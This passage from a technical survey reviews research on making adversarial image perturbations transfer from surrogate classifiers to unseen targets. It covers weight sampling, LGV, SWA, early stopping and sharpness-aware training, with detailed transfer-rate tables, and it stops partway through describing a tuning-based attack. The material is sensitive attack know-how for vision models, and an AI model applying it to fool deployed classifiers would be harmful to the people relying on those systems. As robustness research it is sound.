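The derivation connects the ball to the Gaussian only loosely, because the Gaussian's samples fall far outside the ball. With σ = 0.009, a random change to 25 million weights has a length of about 0.009 × 5,000 = 45, while the ball has a radius of 1. A random step raises the loss much less than a worst-case step of the same length, so fine-tuning against short worst-case steps may still help with long random ones, but the derivation doesn't guarantee it.

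Fine-tuning seems to help a little. On CIFAR-10, the worst of 100 networks sampled with this σ reached 90.6% test accuracy, compared with 91.7% at the centre. After fine-tuning, the figures were 91.9% and 92.7%, so the gap narrowed from 1.1 to 0.7 points.

### Results with and without fine-tuning

The isotropic Gaussian gives every weight the same variance. Li and colleagues also tried SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that a network passes through during training. Its mean is the average of those weights, and its covariance reflects how much they varied. The team used a separate variance for each weight and ignored correlations, because including them made little difference, and then added a small isotropic term.

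The table gives I-FGSM transfer rates in percent. The CIFAR-10 column is an average over six targets, using a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 4/255. The other columns are ImageNet targets, using a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8/255.

| Surrogate | CIFAR-10 average | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained network, no sampling | 43.1 | 39.2 | 29.2 | 15.6 |
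| Isotropic samples, no fine-tuning | 57.4 | 66.7 | 55.6 | 31.0 |
| Isotropic samples after fine-tuning | 79.0 | 93.5 | 90.2 | 51.0 |
| SWAG samples after fine-tuning | 83.4 | 97.7 | 97.1 | 73.2 |

On CIFAR-10, sampling adds 14 points, fine-tuning another 22 and SWAG four more. SWAG helps most on Inception-v3, the hardest of these targets. The last row doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian's shape, because SWAG also moves the centre to an average of many weight settings, and the team raised the fine-tuning learning rate from 0.001 to 0.05 when using it.

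Li and colleagues also compared their full method with the published cSGLD results at 4/255. It did 13 to 30 points better against the four targets that were not ResNet-50s. Their method draws all its samples from around one solution, whereas cSGLD draws from several, so covering many minima isn't necessary for good transfer. Gubri and colleagues had found SWAG weaker than cSGLD on ImageNet, but they collected the SWAG weights at a learning rate of 0.001, a fiftieth of the rate that Li and colleagues used.

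### Treating the input as random too

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) extends this method by also adding random noise to the image. Different models preprocess images differently, so the target may not receive exactly the same pixels as the surrogate. At each step, the attack averages the gradient over five sets of weights and five noisy copies of the image, so it computes 25 gradients instead of one.

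Fine-tuning also includes a matching worst-case term. For each training image, the algorithm finds the direction in which a small change raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to reduce that effect. The same finite-difference approximation keeps the computation manageable. The paper notes that this method resembles adversarial training.

They used a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten ImageNet targets, half of which were transformers or other networks without convolutions. At 8/255, the average transfer rate rose from 56.1% for their earlier method to 75.2%. On CIFAR-10, at 4/255, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.5%. The ImageNet gain came mostly from targets very different from the surrogate. The rate on ViT-B rose from 24.0% to 58.2%, while the rate on VGG-19 was already 97.1%.

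Without fine-tuning, isotropic noise on both weights and inputs gave 45.1%, 17 points more than noise on the weights alone. Fitting the input noise to the perturbations the attack had passed through raised this to 56.4%, slightly more than the earlier method achieved with fine-tuning.

### Sampling and flattening compared

The extension's tests also help separate the effects of sampling from those of flattening, because they include fine-tuning with each worst-case term switched off. The table gives average transfer rates in percent over the same ten ImageNet targets.

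| Fine-tuning | No worst-case input term | With worst-case input term |
|---|---|---|
| No worst-case weight term | 47.7 | 74.3 |
| With worst-case weight term | 55.6 | 75.2 |

The plain attack on the pretrained network had a success rate of 20.5%. Sampling weights around that network, without fine-tuning, raised the rate to about 28%. Sampling combined with ordinary fine-tuning reached 47.7%, and the worst-case weight term added another eight points. Without the input term, the total gain over the plain attack was 35 points, of which 27 came from sampling and ordinary fine-tuning. When fine-tuning includes the input term, the weight term adds less than one point.

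The whole 22-point gain from fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be credited to flatter weights, because some of it may come from the extra training itself. But ordinary fine-tuning at a high learning rate may also lead to flatter weights, so flatness may contribute more than eight points. Li and colleagues infer flatness in both weight space and input space from the form of their objective and don't measure either. Their tables also don't include an attack that uses the fine-tuned weights without sampling, which would show how much those weights help on their own.

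## Collecting and averaging weights around one trained model

Bayesian attacks sample surrogates from several minima or from random noise around one network. An attacker can also get surrogates from ordinary training, by continuing to train a trained network and saving its weights at intervals. A high learning rate keeps the weights moving between saves. The attacker can then attack the saved networks in turn or average their weights into a single network. Averaging is the older idea, and researchers first used it to make classifiers more accurate.

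### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) introduced stochastic weight averaging (SWA) in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They start from a network that has finished or nearly finished training and continue, either at a constant learning rate or in short cycles that each begin at a higher rate and end at a lower one. After every epoch or cycle, they add the current weights w to a running average of the n sets they already have:

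$$w_{\text{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n\, w_{\text{SWA}} + w}{n+1}.$$

A final pass through the training images recalculates the statistics that the batch-normalisation layers use, since the old ones don't match the averaged weights.

Each training update uses only a small batch of images, so at a constant learning rate the weights keep moving around the minimum instead of settling in it. Because the weight space has millions of dimensions, nearly all the points that training passes through lie at about the same distance R from the centre, and it almost never reaches the centre. The average of K independent points would be about R/√K from the centre, or 0.16R for 40 points. Successive training points are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller, but averaging can still help a lot. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet at a constant rate on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs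 in 100 classes. The individual networks classified about 65% of the test images correctly, and the network with their averaged weights classified 81.7%. On ImageNet, ten more epochs of training with weight averaging raised the accuracy of a fully trained ResNet-50 from 76.2% to 77.0%.

They also found that the loss rises more slowly along random directions in weight space around the average than around a conventionally trained network. The conventional network lies near the edge of a wide flat region, close to a steep slope. The training loss and the test error have similar shapes but are slightly shifted relative to each other, so a point in the middle of the region is more likely to have a low test error than one at the edge. Gubri and colleagues later adapted this argument to surrogates and targets.

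But the average may also work well because it imitates an ensemble. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the weights $w_i$ and the average, then a network's output is approximately

$$f(w_i) \approx f(w_{\text{SWA}}) + \nabla f(w_{\text{SWA}}) \cdot \Delta_i.$$

The differences add up to zero, so averaging the outputs cancels the second term and leaves the output of the averaged network. In one test on CIFAR-100, the averaged network chose the same label as the ensemble for 95.3% of images, while consecutive members of the ensemble agreed on at most 87.3%. *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (2022) also cites an argument that SWA may improve generalisation whatever the shape of the loss. It is therefore hard to tell whether an averaged network generalises or transfers well because it is flat.

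### How LGV collects and uses its weights

LGV starts from an ordinary trained network. In their experiments, Gubri and colleagues used ResNet-50s that had trained on ImageNet for 130 epochs, and then proceeded as follows:

1. Set the learning rate to 0.05, half its value at the start of the original training, and keep it constant.
2. Train for ten more epochs and save the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 sets.
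3. Shuffle the 40 sets and attack a different one at each step, cycling through the list as with the cSGLD samples.

A 50-step attack therefore uses every set once and ten of them a second time. It needs no more gradient computations than an attack on one network. The extra training adds 7.7% to the original 130 epochs, and five extra epochs give nearly the same transfer rates on most targets.

The high learning rate matters most. During the first extra epochs, the training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1, which Gubri and colleagues interpret as the network leaving its original minimum. Unlike SWA on ImageNet, the extra training makes the surrogate a worse classifier. The 40 networks together reach 70.8% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the initial network. Learning rates from 0.01 to 0.1 reliably improve transfer. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 cuts the transfer rate to another ResNet-50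 from 95% to 9%, because training becomes chaotic.

### Transfer rates

Gubri and colleagues tested LGV on eight ImageNet classifiers: four ResNets or close relatives, DenseNet-201, VGG-19, Inception v1 and Inception v3. They attacked 2,000 images that all eight classified correctly, using a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 50 steps. The table gives average transfer rates in percent over three runs, each with a different initial ResNet-50.

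| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 29.6 | 17.5 | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| With random noise on its weights | 60.6 | 40.5 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 6.6 |
| With ghost networks | 63.9 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| With SGM | 64.4 | 49.1 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 10.7 |
| With SGM, momentum and random resizing | 80.9 | 66.9 | 50.9 | 56.0 | 23.6 |
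| Average of the LGV weights | 84.9 | 63.9 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 12.2 |
| All 40 LGV weight sets | 95.4 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 25.3 |

LGV alone did better on all eight targets than every tested combination of ghost networks, SGM, momentum and random image resizing. Its smallest lead was just under two points, on Inception v3. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the other four methods work on a finished network, while LGV needs the training data and enough computing power to train for several epochs on ImageNet.

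Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised its transfer rate from 25.3% to 45.4% on Inception v3 and from 69.3% to 82.3% on DenseNet-201. LGV's forty networks don't fully prevent overfitting, since its success rate against the two Inception models was already falling by the fiftieth step.

### Noise on the weights and noise on the gradient

As in the Bayesian experiments, even random changes to the weights help. At every step of this attack, Gubri and colleagues added new Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to each of the network's 25.6 million weights, which moved the weights a total distance of about 25. When they added noise directly to the image gradient instead, the transfer rate hardly changed, at 46.4% on ResNet-50 and 5.6% on Inception v3.

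Gubri (2023), in *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples*, explains the difference with a linear approximation. For weights $w_0$ and noise e,

$$\nabla_x L(x; w_0 + e) \approx \nabla_x L(x; w_0) + J e,$$

where the matrix J describes how the image gradient changes when the weights change. If e has covariance σ²I, the gradient's noise has covariance σ²JJᵀ. It therefore varies most in the directions where the gradient depends most on the exact weights. Separately trained networks probably disagree most in those directions too, so varying them should stop the attack from relying on them. An earlier method did improve transfer by averaging gradients over several noisy copies of the image, but Gubri attributes that to the averaging.

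Weight noise improves transfer only within a narrow range of standard deviations, and only if the attack keeps drawing new noise. When Gubri and colleagues ran the whole attack on a single displaced network, none of the ten random directions they tried improved transfer. A single ghost network doesn't help either. Each draw also disrupts the batch-normalisation statistics, and recalculating them took a forward pass over 10% of the training data. LGV avoids this step because the statistics are updated during training.

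### How much flatter the weights are

To measure sharpness in weight space, Gubri and colleagues estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and its trace on 10,000 training images. They also moved the weights a distance of 100 in ten random directions and recorded how much the loss on ordinary images rose. Based on the trace, this rise should average ½ × 100² × trace/p for a model with p weights.

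| Weights | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network | 558 | 16,258 | 3.18 | 6.67 |
| Individual LGV networks | 168 | 4,295 | 0.84 | 1.12 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 30 | 1,837 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

LGV finds flatter weights by all three measures. The average's largest eigenvalue is almost 19 times smaller than the initial network's, and its trace is nearly nine times smaller. The prediction based on curvature at the centre is close for the average but far too low for the initial network, whose loss must rise faster at a distance than predicted.

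But the flattest point isn't always the best surrogate. Gubri and colleagues also tested surrogates along the straight line from the LGV average back to the initial network. For targets in the ResNet family, the best single surrogate lay between 15% and 54% of the way back. They note that the loss on ordinary images also looks flat there, so this doesn't contradict their account. Still, something other than flatness must determine where on that stretch the best surrogate lies.

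### The plots behind the misalignment hypothesis

To look for the shift that the surrogate-target misalignment hypothesis assumes, Gubri and colleagues plotted the losses of surrogates and targets on a plane through three images: the original x, an adversarial example $x_{\text{LGV}}$ crafted on the LGV networks, and another, $x_{\text{DNN}}$, crafted on the initial network. The axes of the plot are the directions

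$$u = x_{\text{LGV}} - x, \qquad v = (x_{\text{DNN}} - x) - \frac{\langle x_{\text{DNN}} - x,\, u\rangle}{\langle u, u\rangle}\, u.$$

The first axis points towards the LGV example. The second is the part of the other perturbation perpendicular to the first. For these plots, the attacks limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 3 instead of limiting the change to each pixel, because the permitted images then form a disc in each plane. Gubri and colleagues averaged the losses over 500 discs, each centred on a different photograph.

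The initial network's loss has a high, narrow peak that strongly attracts the attack. The LGV loss is much smoother, and its adversarial examples lie in a wide region of high loss. The ResNet-50 target's contours resemble LGV's but are somewhat shifted, as the hypothesis predicts. The plots for other targets show the same pattern.

In further plots comparing pairs of surrogates, individual LGV networks give flatter adversarial examples than the initial network, the LGV average gives flatter ones still, and the full set of 40 networks gives the flattest. The initial network, individual LGV networks and LGV average rank in the same order for flatness in weight space, so the two kinds of flatness increase together here.

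The plots fit the hypothesis but are a weak test of it. They show only two of 150,528 dimensions, and the attacks determined which two. Since LGV examples usually fool the target, the target's loss must be high near them regardless of why they transfer. The LGV surface also looks smooth partly because it is an average over 40 networks. Gubri and colleagues do not report the size of the shift or the curvature around the adversarial images.

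### Flatter networks that transfer less well

The individual LGV networks are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis. Their largest eigenvalue is less than a third of the initial network's, and their adversarial examples are flatter in input space. But when Gubri and colleagues compare each of the 40 with the initial network it came from, in the appendix to the LGV paper, they find that the initial network is generally the better surrogate. None of the 40 consistently beats it across the eight targets.

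Flatness could still help transfer, because a loss of accuracy in the individual networks could be hiding the benefit. Each one is a snapshot from noisy training at a high learning rate and is probably less accurate than the initial network, as the individual networks were in the CIFAR-100 experiment. But flatness in both weight space and input space clearly isn't enough for good transfer.

The LGV average is flatter and a much better surrogate, although it too classifies less accurately than the initial network (72.2% against 76.1%). The ensemble explanation also applies here, because Gubri and colleagues show that the average's image gradient approximates the mean gradient of the 40 networks. The first-order differences cancel, as they do for outputs. The average may transfer well because it is flat, because it approximates an ensemble of 40 networks, or for both reasons.

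### The directions that training explores

The full LGV set beats its own average by 10 to 27 percentage points, so the differences between the networks contribute a great deal. To study them, Gubri and colleagues considered every point that an attacker can reach from the average by combining these differences:

$$S = \{\, w_{\text{SWA}} + Pz \,\},$$

where each column of P is one network's deviation from the average and z contains 40 numbers. S is a tiny part of weight space, with at most 40 dimensions out of 25.6 million.

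The table gives transfer rates, in percent at 4/255, for surrogates built by adding different kinds of deviation to the LGV average or to the initial network. The figures come from separate runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

| Centre | Deviations | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial network | Random noise in all directions | 60.8 | 23.1 | 6.8 |
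| Initial network | From a separate LGV run, halved | 73.3 | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| LGV average | Random noise in all directions | 90.4 | 50.0 | 13.4 |
| LGV average | From a separate LGV run | 94.3 | 62.2 | 18.7 |
| LGV average | Random points in S | 96.0 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| LGV average | Its own, as collected | 95.4 | 69.7 | 25.4 |

Random points in S do almost as well as the 40 collected networks, so those particular networks aren't special. But the directions of their deviations matter, since on DenseNet-201 the collected deviations beat random noise around the same centre by almost 20 points.

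The table also allows a rough comparison between the effects of the centre and the deviations. With random noise in both cases, moving the centre from the initial network to the LGV average adds 30 points on ResNet-50, 27 on DenseNet-201 and 7 on Inception v3. Replacing that noise with the collected deviations adds another 5, 20 and 12. The flatter centre contributes more than the deviations on the two related architectures, but less on Inception v3. On ResNet-50 there was little room left for the deviations to help.

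A flat centre also allows larger deviations. Around the initial network, Gubri and colleagues had to halve the deviations taken from the other LGV run, because full-size deviations lowered the transfer rate by 33 points on average. The best standard deviation for random noise was also smaller around the initial network (0.005) than around the LGV average (0.01). Flatness may thus help indirectly, by letting the surrogates differ more from each other while still working as classifiers.

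It is surprising that deviations from a separate run help at all, because that run started from an independently trained network. Its units have no reason to appear in the same order or serve the same functions, so matching the two networks weight by weight should make little sense. However, the amount by which each layer varies could carry over. This is consistent with Li, Guo and colleagues' Bayesian experiments, where a separate variance for each weight worked about as well as a model that included correlations. Comparing LGV's deviations with noise of the same per-layer variance would help test this.

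Gubri and colleagues also removed directions from S, starting with those in which the weights varied least. Against ResNet-50, each direction's contribution to transfer was almost proportional to its share of the variance. Against the Inceptions, all directions contributed about equally, and DenseNet-201 and VGG-19 fell in between. The directions in which LGV's weights vary most therefore appear to be specific to the surrogate's architecture. This fits the finding that a learning rate of 0.1 worked best against the Inception targets, twice the best rate for the ResNet family.

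### Why plain SWA helps much less

In their later study, *Going Further*, Gubri and colleagues also tested SWA without LGV's high learning rate. They averaged the weights from the last quarter of an ordinary training run. The table gives transfer rates for ResNet-50 surrogates at 4/255, averaged over ten ImageNet targets, including two vision transformers.

| Surrogate | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|
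| Ordinary training | 17.8% |
| SWA over the last quarter of training | 20.8% |
| Average of the LGV weights | 38.7% |
| All LGV weight sets | 53.5% |

Plain SWA adds only three points, while the LGV average adds 21. On CIFAR-10, plain SWA raised the rate from 56.1% to 60.3%.

The likely reason is that the weights move less than in LGV. In the last quarter of the ImageNet run, the learning rate had fallen to 0.001, a fiftieth of LGV's, so the average covers a much smaller region. Gubri and colleagues point out that SWA stays in the basin that ordinary training has already reached. The settings that suit accuracy also differ from those that suit transfer. The original SWA experiments on ImageNet used learning-rate cycles that started at 0.001 and gained accuracy, whereas averaging at a learning rate of 0.05 loses four points of accuracy but gives a much better surrogate.

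### The dispute over skip connections

Wu and colleagues concluded from experiments with SGM that skip connections are important for transfer. Gubri and colleagues argue that LGV weakens this conclusion, because it transfers better with the ordinary gradient. They suggest that SGM and ghost networks need little compute but are poor substitutes for sampling nearby weights. If so, neither should add much to LGV. The table shows transfer rates in percent for both types of budget.

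| Budget | Surrogate | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception v1 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 per pixel | LGV | 95.4 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 58.1 | 25.3 |
| | LGV with ghost networks | 94.2 | 66.9 | 66.6 | 56.2 | 24.4 |
| | LGV with SGM | 86.9 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 61.5 | 31.7 |
| Straight-line distance of 3 | LGV | 96.3 | 79.6 | 78.0 | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| | LGV with ghost networks | 95.8 | 77.7 | 77.5 | 71.0 | 41.5 |
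| | LGV with SGM | 85.8 | 59.5 | 68.5 | 62.2 | 34.4 |

Ghost networks slightly lower LGV's transfer rate on every target, which fits the idea that they are a weaker version of what LGV does. With the per-pixel budget, SGM lowers the rate on the five targets that have skip connections or DenseNet's similar links between layers, and raises it on the three that have neither, VGG-19 and the two Inceptions. SGM may discard parts of the gradient that matter for targets built like the surrogate but are of little use elsewhere. This can't be the whole explanation, because with the straight-line budget SGM lowers the rate on all eight targets, by 8 to 20 points.

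SGM's decay factor may also be a cause. Gubri and colleagues used γ = 0.2, which suits ordinary ResNets. LGV already reduces the attack's dependence on one network's gradient, so it might combine better with a weaker decay.

These results show that an attack can transfer very well without favouring skip connections in the gradient. Skip connections may still matter, because every surrogate in the experiments was a ResNet-50 and had them. Gubri and colleagues also cite evidence that skip connections flatten the loss on ordinary images. Skip connections could therefore contribute to LGV's success through flatness, which would make the two explanations compatible.

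LGV has the clearer advantage as a method. In the later study, it averaged 53.5% over the ten targets, compared with 29.3% for SGM and 27.8% for ghost networks. However, SGM did slightly better against the Swin transformer, at 7.9% to LGV's 6.5%.

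## Early stopping and sharpness-aware training

LGV improves a surrogate by training it for longer at a high learning rate. On an ordinary schedule, though, stopping training earlier can produce a better surrogate. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) tested a ResNet-18 as a surrogate at different points in its training. Its transfer rate against five targets rose sharply in the first epochs and then gradually declined.

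In *Going Further*, first posted in 2023, Gubri and colleagues found the same pattern with ResNet-50s. They trained the CIFAR-10 surrogates for 150 epochs and the ImageNet surrogate for 90, and transfer was best about one or two thirds of the way through. Accuracy on ordinary images kept rising while transfer fell. But the transfer rate against the two vision transformers among the ImageNet targets was low and levelled off instead of falling.

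Early stopping raised the average transfer rate at 4/255 from 56.1% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, but only from 17.8% to 20.0% on ImageNet.

### The robust-features explanation

Benz and colleagues proposed that the decline occurs because networks learn mainly robust features first and non-robust ones later, and because robust features transfer better. A feature is any pattern in the image that helps to predict the label. It is robust if it still helps after an attacker has changed the image within a given budget, and non-robust if it helps only on unaltered images.

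To test which features a network learns first, they built a dataset in which each image's robust features pointed to one class and its non-robust features to another. Within a few epochs, the network predicted the class indicated by the robust features about 80% of the time. That share then fell sharply, and the network eventually favored the class indicated by the non-robust features. But this dataset forces the network to choose between the two kinds of feature. In ordinary photographs both point to the same label, so a network can learn the non-robust features without giving up the robust ones.

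They also found that surrogates without batch normalisation transferred better, and again suggested that these networks seemed to rely less on non-robust features. Removing batch normalisation from a ResNet-50 raised I-FGSM's transfer rate to Inception-v3 from 34.2% to 72.1%, but made the surrogate a less accurate classifier.

They measured feature robustness as the cosine similarity between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a slightly perturbed copy. This similarity fell during training and was lower with batch normalisation. However, it reflects how steady the gradient's direction is in input space, which is closely related to model smoothness, so the results also fit the view that a surrogate transfers less well as its loss becomes less smooth.

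### Tests on robust and non-robust datasets

Gubri and colleagues tested the explanation with altered versions of CIFAR-10 that Ilyas and colleagues had made in 2019. One contains mostly robust features and another mostly non-robust ones. In two more, only non-robust features predict the labels.

First, they trained one ResNet-50 surrogate on the robust dataset and one on the non-robust dataset, and used them to attack ten ordinary networks. If networks replace robust features with non-robust ones later in training, transfer should fall during that period for the robust dataset and rise for the non-robust one. Instead, transfer from both surrogates peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then fell, as it did with the original CIFAR-10.

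Gubri and colleagues then trained the surrogate on the original images and attacked four targets, each trained on a different altered dataset. The same surrogate training epoch gave the best transfer to all four. They concluded that early stopping doesn't favour robust features over non-robust ones, since the partly trained surrogate was better against both kinds of target.

The first test is weaker than it looks because Benz and colleagues describe its non-robust dataset as containing both robust and non-robust features. Gubri and colleagues left the two purer datasets out of this test because training on them was unstable, but they included them in the second. Robustness is also a matter of degree. If a network learns more robust features first, even among those classed as non-robust, transfer could decline late in training on every dataset. The results are therefore stronger evidence against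 a simple switch from robust to non-robust features than against this gradual shift.

*Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement* (2020) also found no sign of a late shift. The success rate of PGD attacks rose early in training, as the network became more accurate, and then stayed fairly constant. But these attacks targeted the network itself, so they don't directly explain why transfer declines.

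### What happens when the learning rate drops

The learning rate predicts the peak in transfer better than the number of epochs does. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the rate started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epochs 50 and 100. The best surrogate for each of the ten targets came from epochs 51 to 55. On ImageNet, where the rate dropped at epochs 30 and 60, the best epochs for the convolutional targets were 31, 35, 62 and 67.

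Gubri and colleagues then trained five surrogates, each with a single learning-rate drop, at epoch 25, 50, 75, 100 or 125. The peak in transfer moved with the drop. It was smaller when the drop came at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial convergence. When they kept the learning rate constant, transfer levelled off without a peak.

For the standard schedule, they also estimated the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace in weight space after every epoch, using 1,000 training images. Both fell abruptly at each learning-rate drop, just as transfer peaked. Sharpness then slowly rose while transfer declined.

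Gubri and colleagues compare training to crossing a valley. At a high learning rate, the weights jump from side to side, and smaller steps let them descend towards the bottom. Further training takes them into a deep, narrow hole, where the network's features are too specific to transfer well. To check the first part of this account, they estimated how far individual updates overshot the lowest point in their direction. Updates overshot more in the five epochs before the first drop in learning rate than in the five after it.

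Moving the learning rate drop shows that the learning rate affects transfer, but not that sharpness is the reason. A lower learning rate also reduces the noise in the updates, lets the training loss fall and may change which features the network learns. *ModelDiff* (2022) compared CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images with others trained with a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. The second group, whose training was less noisy, relied more on certain simple features, such as rectangular shapes as a sign of trucks. The comparison used separate training runs, so it doesn't show what happens after a drop, but it does show that the learned features could change as well as the sharpness.

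### How SAM chooses flatter weights

A more direct test is to train the surrogate for flatness. Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) in 2020 to improve accuracy on new data. Like the Bayesian fine-tuning method, it lowers the worst loss within a radius, here ρ, of the current weights. Each update has two parts:

1. Compute the gradient at the current weights $w_t$ and find the point a distance ρ uphill, using $e_t = \rho\,\nabla L(w_t)/\lVert\nabla L(w_t)\rVert_2$.
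2. Compute the gradient at that point, but apply it to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha_t\left(\nabla L(w_t+e_t)+\lambda w_t\right).$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The second gradient roughly doubles the training computation.

The radius ρ determines how much training accuracy SAM trades for flatness. Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0 and a curvature of 20, and another has a loss of 0.3 and a curvature of 2. With ρ = 0.05, the worst nearby losses are 0.025 and 0.3025, so SAM's objective is still lower at the sharp minimum. With ρ = 0.3, they are 0.9 and 0.39, so it is lower at the flat one.

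Even with its usual radius of 0.05, SAM produced better surrogates than early stopping. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 surrogate, Gubri and colleagues measured an average transfer rate of 18.7% for SAM, 14.5% for early stopping and 13.3% for full ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-50, the rates were 77.3%, 67.7% and 56.6%.

### A larger radius

They then looked for the radius that gave the best transfer, using separate CIFAR-10 surrogates, targets and images so that the final targets did not influence the choice. Every version of SAM transferred best with a larger radius than its usual one. For SAM itself, the paper's main text gives the large radius as 0.3, while its list of settings gives 0.4.

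The table shows average transfer rates over ten targets at 4/255, with ResNet-50 surrogates. The cost is the number of forward and backward passes during training, relative to full ordinary training. All three SAM methods use a large radius.

| Surrogate training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost on ImageNet | Cost on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.81% | 56.06% | 1 | 1 |
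| Ordinary, stopped early | 19.97% | 70.16% | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| LookSAM | 34.92% | 77.49% | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| SAM | 48.75% | 85.50% | 2 | 2 |
| AGSAM | 53.14% | 85.72% | 2 | 2 |

On ImageNet, SAM improves transfer by 31 percentage points over ordinary training, while early stopping improves it by only two. A single SAM network comes within five points of LGV's 40 sets of weights (53.5%), and AGSAM almost matches LGV. AGSAM modifies both steps of SAM, in part by adapting the uphill step to the scale of the weights. SAM transfers best at the end of training, so the attacker doesn't have to find a good stopping point. For early stopping, Gubri and colleagues chose the epoch by testing every saved network against a separate set of targets.

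LookSAM reduces SAM's computation by recomputing the uphill step only once every five updates. It was unstable at the start, so training used full SAM for the first three epochs, which raised the total computation slightly above 1.2 times that of standard training. LookSAM gains 17 points on ImageNet for less than a quarter more computation. On CIFAR-10, a large radius helped it only slightly more than the usual one, perhaps because large steps need to be recomputed more often.

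Transfer rates varied widely between targets. On ImageNet, SAM raised the rate from 16.2% to 58.2% against VGG-19 and from 16.4% to 55.6% against DenseNet-201, but only from 8.0% to 20.5% against Inception v3 and from 1.8% to 4.0% against the transformer ViT-B/16. Slight adversarial training, which uses very small perturbations, had a similar average transfer rate to SAM on ImageNet but did much better against the transformers.

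### Lower accuracy and stronger weight decay

Higher classification accuracy does not explain why SAM surrogates trained with the large radius transfer better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 69.8% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.3% with the usual SAM radius, but only 67.9% with the large one. The ResNet-50's accuracy also fell, from 75.7% to 74.5%. On CIFAR-10, the large radius gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training (94.6% against 94.5%), although transfer was almost 30 points higher.

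Stronger weight decay did not reproduce SAM's benefit, so not every stronger constraint on the weights helps. Gubri and colleagues tried seven strengths of weight decay on three sizes of ResNet, again on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the best strength was the one they had used to train the targets, while ResNet-18 did better with less. It is less clear why the targets' setting worked best for the two larger networks. The match between surrogate and target might matter, or that setting might suit these networks.

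The SAM results are stronger evidence that flatness helps transfer than the learning-rate results, because SAM's training objective targets sharpness. But Gubri and colleagues report Hessian measurements only for ordinary training, so it isn't known how much flatter the SAM surrogates were. They also cite work arguing that sharpness-aware methods change what a network learns in other ways, and they leave open whether those changes affect transfer.

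### Other attacks on a SAM surrogate

An attacker can use the SAM network as the base for other methods. Gubri and colleagues tried nine methods on ImageNet, and each did better on the large-radius SAM surrogate than on an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows average transfer rates at 4/255. The last two columns show how many points each method adds to the basic iterative attack on the same base.

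| Method | Ordinary base | SAM base | Added to ordinary base | Added to SAM base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative attack | 17.8% | 48.8% | | |
| Ghost networks | 27.8% | 52.8% | 10 | 4 |
| SGM | 29.3% | 51.5% | 11 | 3 |
| LGV | 53.5% | 54.7% | 36 | 6 |
| Momentum | 26.8% | 59.6% | 9 | 11 |
| RAP | 26.2% | 56.2% | 8 | 7 |
| Random resizing | 47.0% | 72.5% | 29 | 24 |

Ghost networks, SGM and LGV all change the surrogate or its gradient, and they add far less to a surrogate trained with SAM than to an ordinary one. Momentum, RAP and random resizing don't change the surrogate, and they keep most or all of their benefit with SAM. This suggests that SAM already provides much of what the first group offers. A lack of room for improvement can't be the main reason for the first group's smaller gains, since random resizing still adds 24 points.

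The overlap is greatest for LGV, which gains only 1.2 points from starting with a SAM network. One explanation is that LGV already reaches flat weights, so starting from them makes little difference. Another is that LGV loses the benefit of SAM, probably because its high learning rate carries the network out of the minimum that SAM found. Gubri and colleagues mention such a conflict as a possible cause and suggest adapting LGV's extra training to SAM.

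The small average gain also combines increases for some target networks with decreases for others. Starting from SAM lowered LGV's transfer rate on ResNet-50 from 93.3% to 88.7% and on ResNet-152 from 78.1% to 74.3%. It raised the rate on VGG-19 from 64.4% to 70.3% and on Inception v1 from 49.3% to 56.8%. If these differences are not due to chance, some effect of the starting network survives the extra training and makes the attack less specific to ResNets. Repeating the runs would help settle this, as would collecting LGV's weights with SAM updates.

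### Tuning the weights during the attack

SAM surrogates require a full training run on data like the target's. Chen, Feng and colleagues avoid this in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Adversarial Weight Tuning* (2024, presented at AAAI 2025). (This is a different Chen from the one behind the Common Weakness Attack.) Their method, AWT, changes a pretrained surrogate while attacking an image and needs no other images.

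Let x be the original image, $x'_t$ the adversarial image after t steps and y the true label. The method tunes the surrogate's weights w to lower

$$L_{\text{AWT}} = L(x'_t, y; w) + L(x, y; w).$$

The second term keeps the surrogate accurate on the original image. Each step of the attack works as follows:

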